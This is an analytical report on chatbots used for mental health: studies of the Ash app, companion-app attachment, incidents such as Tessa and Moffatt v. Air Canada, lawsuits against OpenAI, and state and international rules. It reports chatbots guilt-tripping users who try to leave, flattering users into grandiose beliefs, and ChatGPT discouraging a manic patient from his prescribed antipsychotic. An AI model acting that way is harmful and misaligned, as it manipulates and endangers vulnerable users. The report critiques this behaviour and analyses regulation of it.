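The evidence on whether chatbot users are more likely to seek professional help is mixed. The young adults who used chatbots were no more likely than others to seek it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), whose survey included adolescents, reports that chatbot use was more common among those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health (odds ratio 1.89, confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). If 17% of those who had not seen a doctor used chatbots, this ratio would mean that about 28% of those who had seen one did so. Adolescents may be more likely to see a doctor because a parent arranges it, whereas young adults often have to find and pay for help themselves.

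Young adults who use chatbots for support don't seek professional help more often than their peers, as would be expected if they are more distressed. Chatbots may be replacing some professional help, which the weaker intention to seek therapy among Kai's users also suggests. People may also turn to a chatbot because they can't get other help. Some users told Claude that they had come to it because they could not find or afford a professional, and their realistic alternative may have been no help at all. Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or professionals, but the others may have had no reason to mention one.

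### What the Ash studies can show

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a counselling app that runs on a language model trained partly on records of therapy. Slingshot employees co-wrote two studies of people who used the app in ordinary life. Neither study had a control group.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 Americans who had answered advertisements and had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.79. The fall in depression includes improvement that the app didn't cause, so it can't be compared directly with the effect of 0.40 on depression in the pooled trials of CBT chatbots.

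Some of the improvement probably comes from the entry requirement, a score of at least 10 on one of two questionnaires. Someone whose depression score is usually 9 but rises to 12 in a bad week would qualify that week. When her score returned to 9, the study would record a three-point improvement, even if she had hardly used the app. Hull and colleagues note that the gains exceed those usually seen in control groups and with placebos, but the control and placebo figures come from other studies with different participants.

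Individual results also varied widely around the average. The researchers grouped users by how their symptoms, social support and daily activity changed together. The largest group, 48%, did not respond, while 42% improved steadily and about 10% improved fast.

Many people left the study or stopped using Ash before the end. The researchers began with 1,808 records and excluded 563 as possibly fraudulent. Another 344 people declined to take part, 56 had technical problems and 540 did not meet the criteria. These included answering at least one later questionnaire, so the results leave out anyone who tried Ash once and disappeared. Among the 305 who remained, 97% used the app in the first two weeks but only 43% in weeks seven to ten. Some may have stopped because they felt better and others because it wasn't helping. The researchers estimated missing scores from the answers people had given,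 which works badly if people stopped answering because they had suddenly got worse.

The study also found that users who reported a stronger working alliance after two weeks had less depression at six weeks. Alliance accounted for about 9% of the variation, close to the 8% found in human therapy. As in the Kai trial, though, people who were already recovering by the second week may have rated their alliance with Ash more highly for that reason.

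The second study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,284 people who joined between January and June 2026. It measured each outcome with a single question at the start and again after four weeks.

| Question about | Scale | At the start | After four weeks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
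| Satisfaction with life | 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships | 1–9 | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality | 0–10 | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 0–7 | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Working towards agreed goals with Ash | 1–5 | 3.38 | 3.64 | 0.20 |

The changes are small, and the table includes only people who were still answering questions after a month. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery could explain the changes, and the season could too. If most users live in the northern hemisphere, nearly all of them answered the second time in warmer weather and longer daylight, which might be enough to get them out of the house one more day a month.

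The researchers also checked for a possible harm of flattery by asking whether people believed they had special abilities that others lack. The average answer did not change. This is mildly reassuring, but a few of the 1,284 people could have developed delusions without noticeably changing the average, and such people may have been less likely to complete the survey.

The typical user in this study spent 39 hours in the app over four weeks, or nearly an hour and a half a day. The app may have been open but unused for some of that time, and these users were more active than most. Still, that is a lot of time to take from other activities, and the researchers did not ask what people had given up. People who used Ash on more days ended up slightly more satisfied with life, by about a quarter of a point for every ten extra days. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to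 return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. That advice suits the company that makes the app, and the data don't support it well, because people who feel better may also find it easier to keep up a daily habit.

### Companion apps and the loss of a chatbot

Companies can also encourage people to stay by making it unpleasant to leave. In an audit of companion apps, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that some use emotional appeals when users say goodbye. A chatbot might, for example, use guilt to manipulate a user who is going to bed by telling her that it will be lonely without her.

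In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and colleagues examined what happens when a company changes its chatbot. According to Boles, they compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The first was in February 2023, when the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play. The second was in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which it had announced in advance and which reportedly came across as colder than the previous model.

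The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The updates probably caused the change in mood on the forums, given the timing. But people who write about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users, and those with a complaint have more reason to post, so the posts don't show that a third of ChatGPT users were upset. The researchers analysed words and did not assess anyone's health.

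People return often to companion apps and confide in them, as they do with coaching and counselling bots, though a companion app offers the relationship as an end in itself. Customer-service bots have much less in common with companion apps. The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that people can miss a chatbot even if it wasn't sold as a companion, so a counselling company that replaces its model could distress some clients in the middle of treatment. De Freitas told Boles that attachment is dangerous because it leaves people exposed to whatever the company does next.

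## Incidents and the rules that followed

Usage records help researchers estimate how often conversations go wrong, but contain little about how any one of them did. A well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible and can show how it came about, for instance because a company changed a chatbot without retesting it. Researchers can't tell from the incident how common the failure is, and often can't establish that the chatbot caused what happened next.

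Coincidence makes it hard to tell whether a product with so many users is causing harm. If 25 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis in a given year, that would include 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Reporters and lawyers could find many alarming chat histories among them. To learn whether chatbots add to the number, researchers would have to compare rates of psychosis among similar people who do and don't use them.

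### Tessa

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing the helpline it had run for more than twenty years and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. This is common dieting advice, but focusing on weight loss can feed an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

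Tessa's designers had meant it to be predictable. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based program for women at risk of an eating disorder. Nicholas Jacobson, later the senior author of the Therabot trial, was one of the designers. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a study of a similar chatbot, reports that Tessa had proved effective in a randomised trial.

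But Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, upgraded its system in 2022 and added a feature that let a generative model write new answers. The trial had therefore tested a different program from the one Maxwell used. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would never have agreed to it.

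The generative feature may not explain all of Tessa's bad replies. In October 2022 the director of another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa had urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass blamed prewritten text, but one of Tessa's lead designers denied that her team had written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites a user who told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa's scripted reply, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!", was warm but missed the point.

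Maxwell was testing the chatbot, so her screenshots establish what it wrote but not that it made a patient worse.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked flights at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

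British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

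Moffatt's case is a warning to any company whose chatbot makes promises to calm a customer down, but other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision. Air Canada also weakened its own defence by not producing the contract terms it relied on. The case is not evidence about language models, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

### A patient whose chatbot praised his delusions

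Two London psychiatrists, Shah and Morrin (2026), describe the best-documented case involving a general assistant in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights, came to believe his brain had been perfected, and talked intensively with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His partner and a friend took him to hospital.

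He later gave his doctors the transcript. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly encouraged him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it explained that manic people usually lack insight, and took his question as a sign that he had some. This reasoning would reassure almost any manic person who asked. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited a chatbot's advice as an influence.

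The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, and his doctors recorded his refusal and the reason he gave. Nobody has established that ChatGPT contributed to the mania. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause, and lack of sleep can also bring on mania. The man recovered under a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but he had also stopped using psychedelics, begun sleeping again and taken olanzapine for part of the time.

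By his own account, he had used AI reliably at home and at work for years before he fell ill, which helps to explain why he trusted the replies. He also noticed that another language model, given the same prompt, suggested he see a doctor.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. Because the study included only people who reported harm, these rates may not hold for chatbot users in general.

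These percentages describe 19 unusual people, many of them from a support group, and the researchers had excluded logs that showed no delusions. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have helped to harm. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, such reports can suggest how flattery might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it does.

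### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

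OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Both claims could be true without settling the case, because a chatbot that repeatedly recommends help can still do harm in its other replies, and a person already at risk can be pushed further. OpenAI (2025) submitted transcripts to the court under seal, but the family chose to keep only part of them sealed, so outsiders may be able to check more of each side's account.

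In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco joined this case with eleven others for shared pre-trial handling. The plaintiffs' petition, published with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), alleges that OpenAI fostered dependence through features that build rapport: a memory for intimate details, mannerisms that convey empathy, flattery, and constant availability. The judge found only that the cases were complex and belonged together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. That judge was also not deciding whether ChatGPT was to blame, only whether the case could proceed.

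*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after a similar one from Florida in June. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They also present the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to build dependency. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update supports the claim that a model flattered people, but it describes this as a mistake, not a plan to make them dependent.

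Courts will mostly have to apply older law. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that no state passed a bill on liability for harm from AI in the first half of 2026. In a case against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, the defence argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech and that product liability law does not cover services or ideas (George Mason University, 2026).

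### Laws on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the first laws against AI therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and nobody may offer or advertise it to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need the client's written consent before using it with recorded or transcribed sessions.

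Professionals in Illinois may not let AI draw up treatment plans without review or conduct "therapeutic communication" with clients. The act defines this to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, so a clinic can't use a chatbot even to comfort people between appointments. Professionals also may not let AI detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, this could forbid clinics to use the kind of crisis detection that protected people in the Therabot trial.

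Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), though the rules it counts as bans are rather different. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the details of the five newest.

| State | What the law forbids | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI that practises therapy, including in schools | 2025 |
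| Illinois | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | August 2025 |
| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | 1 January 2027 |

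Tennessee's law concerns what a chatbot claims to be, so a company might comply by changing how it describes the chatbot. Nevada's law sets fines of up to $15,000 per violation, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz contrasts this law with the approach in Utah, which allows mental health chatbots under disclosure rules.

California did not join these states. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

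### Laws on companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is a machine. Operators also need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. The law exempts bots used only for customer service.

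Twelve states enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Many of the laws share provisions, and New York and Washington also require reminders every three hours during long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

Newer laws to protect children regulate chatbot design more directly. In September 2026, California enacted a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm. Companies must check users' ages to apply the law, then delete the age data (LaCasse, *New York's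 governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if it impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Significant harm is a high threshold, so a chatbot that sells someone an unsuitable novel would be unlikely to meet it, but one that steers a pensioner's savings into a much worse fund might.

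From August 2026, the act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

European customers also have a limited right to reach a person. Under a directive that applies from June 2026, people who use a chatbot or similar tool to arrange a financial service online can ask for human help before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. The right doesn't extend to other customer service, such as help with a late parcel.

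Britain's Online Safety Act already covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The extension would cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not one that gave flattering, lawful advice about a quarrel.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that addressed emotional dependence more directly than most Western laws do. The rules would bar providers from designing services to replace social contact or make users addicted. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The exit requirement would apply to companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

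### Which rules fit which failures

Telling users that they were talking to a chatbot would not have prevented any of the three incidents. Maxwell knew that Tessa was a chatbot, Moffatt and Air Canada both accepted that no employee had written the reply, and the patient in London was excited because he was talking to an AI. In some experiments, disclosure also failed to weaken a chatbot's influence, although it has more effect in sales calls.

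Chatbots should refer users to crisis services when they say they are in danger, and the chat logs suggest that chatbots often failed to do so. But if OpenAI's figure in the Raine case is right, ChatGPT gave one user more than 100 referrals, which would count as success under a rule that counts referrals. Such a rule would also have done little for the London patient, who was already in hospital while ChatGPT was advising him against his treatment.

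A reminder every three hours can interrupt a very long session, but it would not have appeared in the four-week trial of friendly and cold models, where people became attached in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. The median conversation that Moore and colleagues analysed was 14 messages long, so even some heavy users might seldom see a reminder.

Limits on claiming to be a therapist address a real deception, because companies have marketed unsafe chatbots as therapists. But NEDA called Tessa a prevention resource, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy. Illinois also exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, which gives companies a reason to describe the same product as "wellness".

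Testing for sycophancy before release would come closest to addressing the fault in the London case. Neither the Illinois law nor California's law on companion chatbots requires such testing, though 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" in a letter to developers in December 2025. The tests would need to include long conversations with simulated users who are becoming unwell.

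Tessa's failure calls for a simpler rule requiring operators to retest a health chatbot and tell their client before changing how it writes answers. In Moffatt's case, ordinary liability worked because the chatbot's answer was plainly wrong, the loss was easy to calculate and Air Canada could afford to pay. A right to reach a human might not have helped, because Moffatt phoned an Air Canada representative the same day and there is no evidence that the representative corrected the mistake.

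Liability works less well when the customer never discovers the loss, as with the investors who chose the worse fund. A duty of loyalty would work better in such cases, because it would require the operator to put the user's interests before its own, as a trustee must. A bank could not then instruct its chatbot to steer savers towards the fund that pays the bank more. The duty is harder to apply to flattery, because a user who enjoys being told she is right may sincerely say it serves her interests.

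### The case against strict rules

Opponents of bans on AI therapy argue that chatbots can fill gaps left by a shortage of therapists, as Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports. The modest benefits in the counselling trials give this argument some support. People who can't find or afford a therapist would still be without one if a ban took away their chatbot.

A ban may also remove some of the safer chatbots along with the worst, and send people to less suitable ones. The Illinois law most affects apps that openly offer therapy, which are the most likely to have clinicians, exercises and crisis procedures. If such an app leaves the state, its users can turn to a general assistant, whose maker can say that it never offered therapy.

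Supporters can reply that the state licenses therapists because people in distress can't easily judge the quality of their care, and that the benefits in trials came from products with unusual safeguards. These are good reasons to keep untested products from calling themselves therapy, but weaker reasons to forbid a product that has done well in a trial and has staff watching for emergencies.

Companies also object to following different rules in each state, and critics want Congress to set a single national standard. A federal executive order is meant to override state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, but it exempts child safety laws, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. Laws on chatbots for minors are therefore probably safer from challenge than the therapy bans, which also affect adults.

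Some measures are far less restrictive than a ban. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association advised people not to use chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional. Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use and why, and consider restricting access during acute psychosis. They acknowledge that restricting access limits a patient's right to receive information, so in the London case they kept the restriction temporary and under review.

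Lawmakers could apply the same idea to products by allowing only versions of a counselling chatbot that its maker has tested, with staff on call and a new evaluation after any major change. Under that rule, a company could offer something like Therabot, but Cass would have had to test a generative model before adding it to Tessa.
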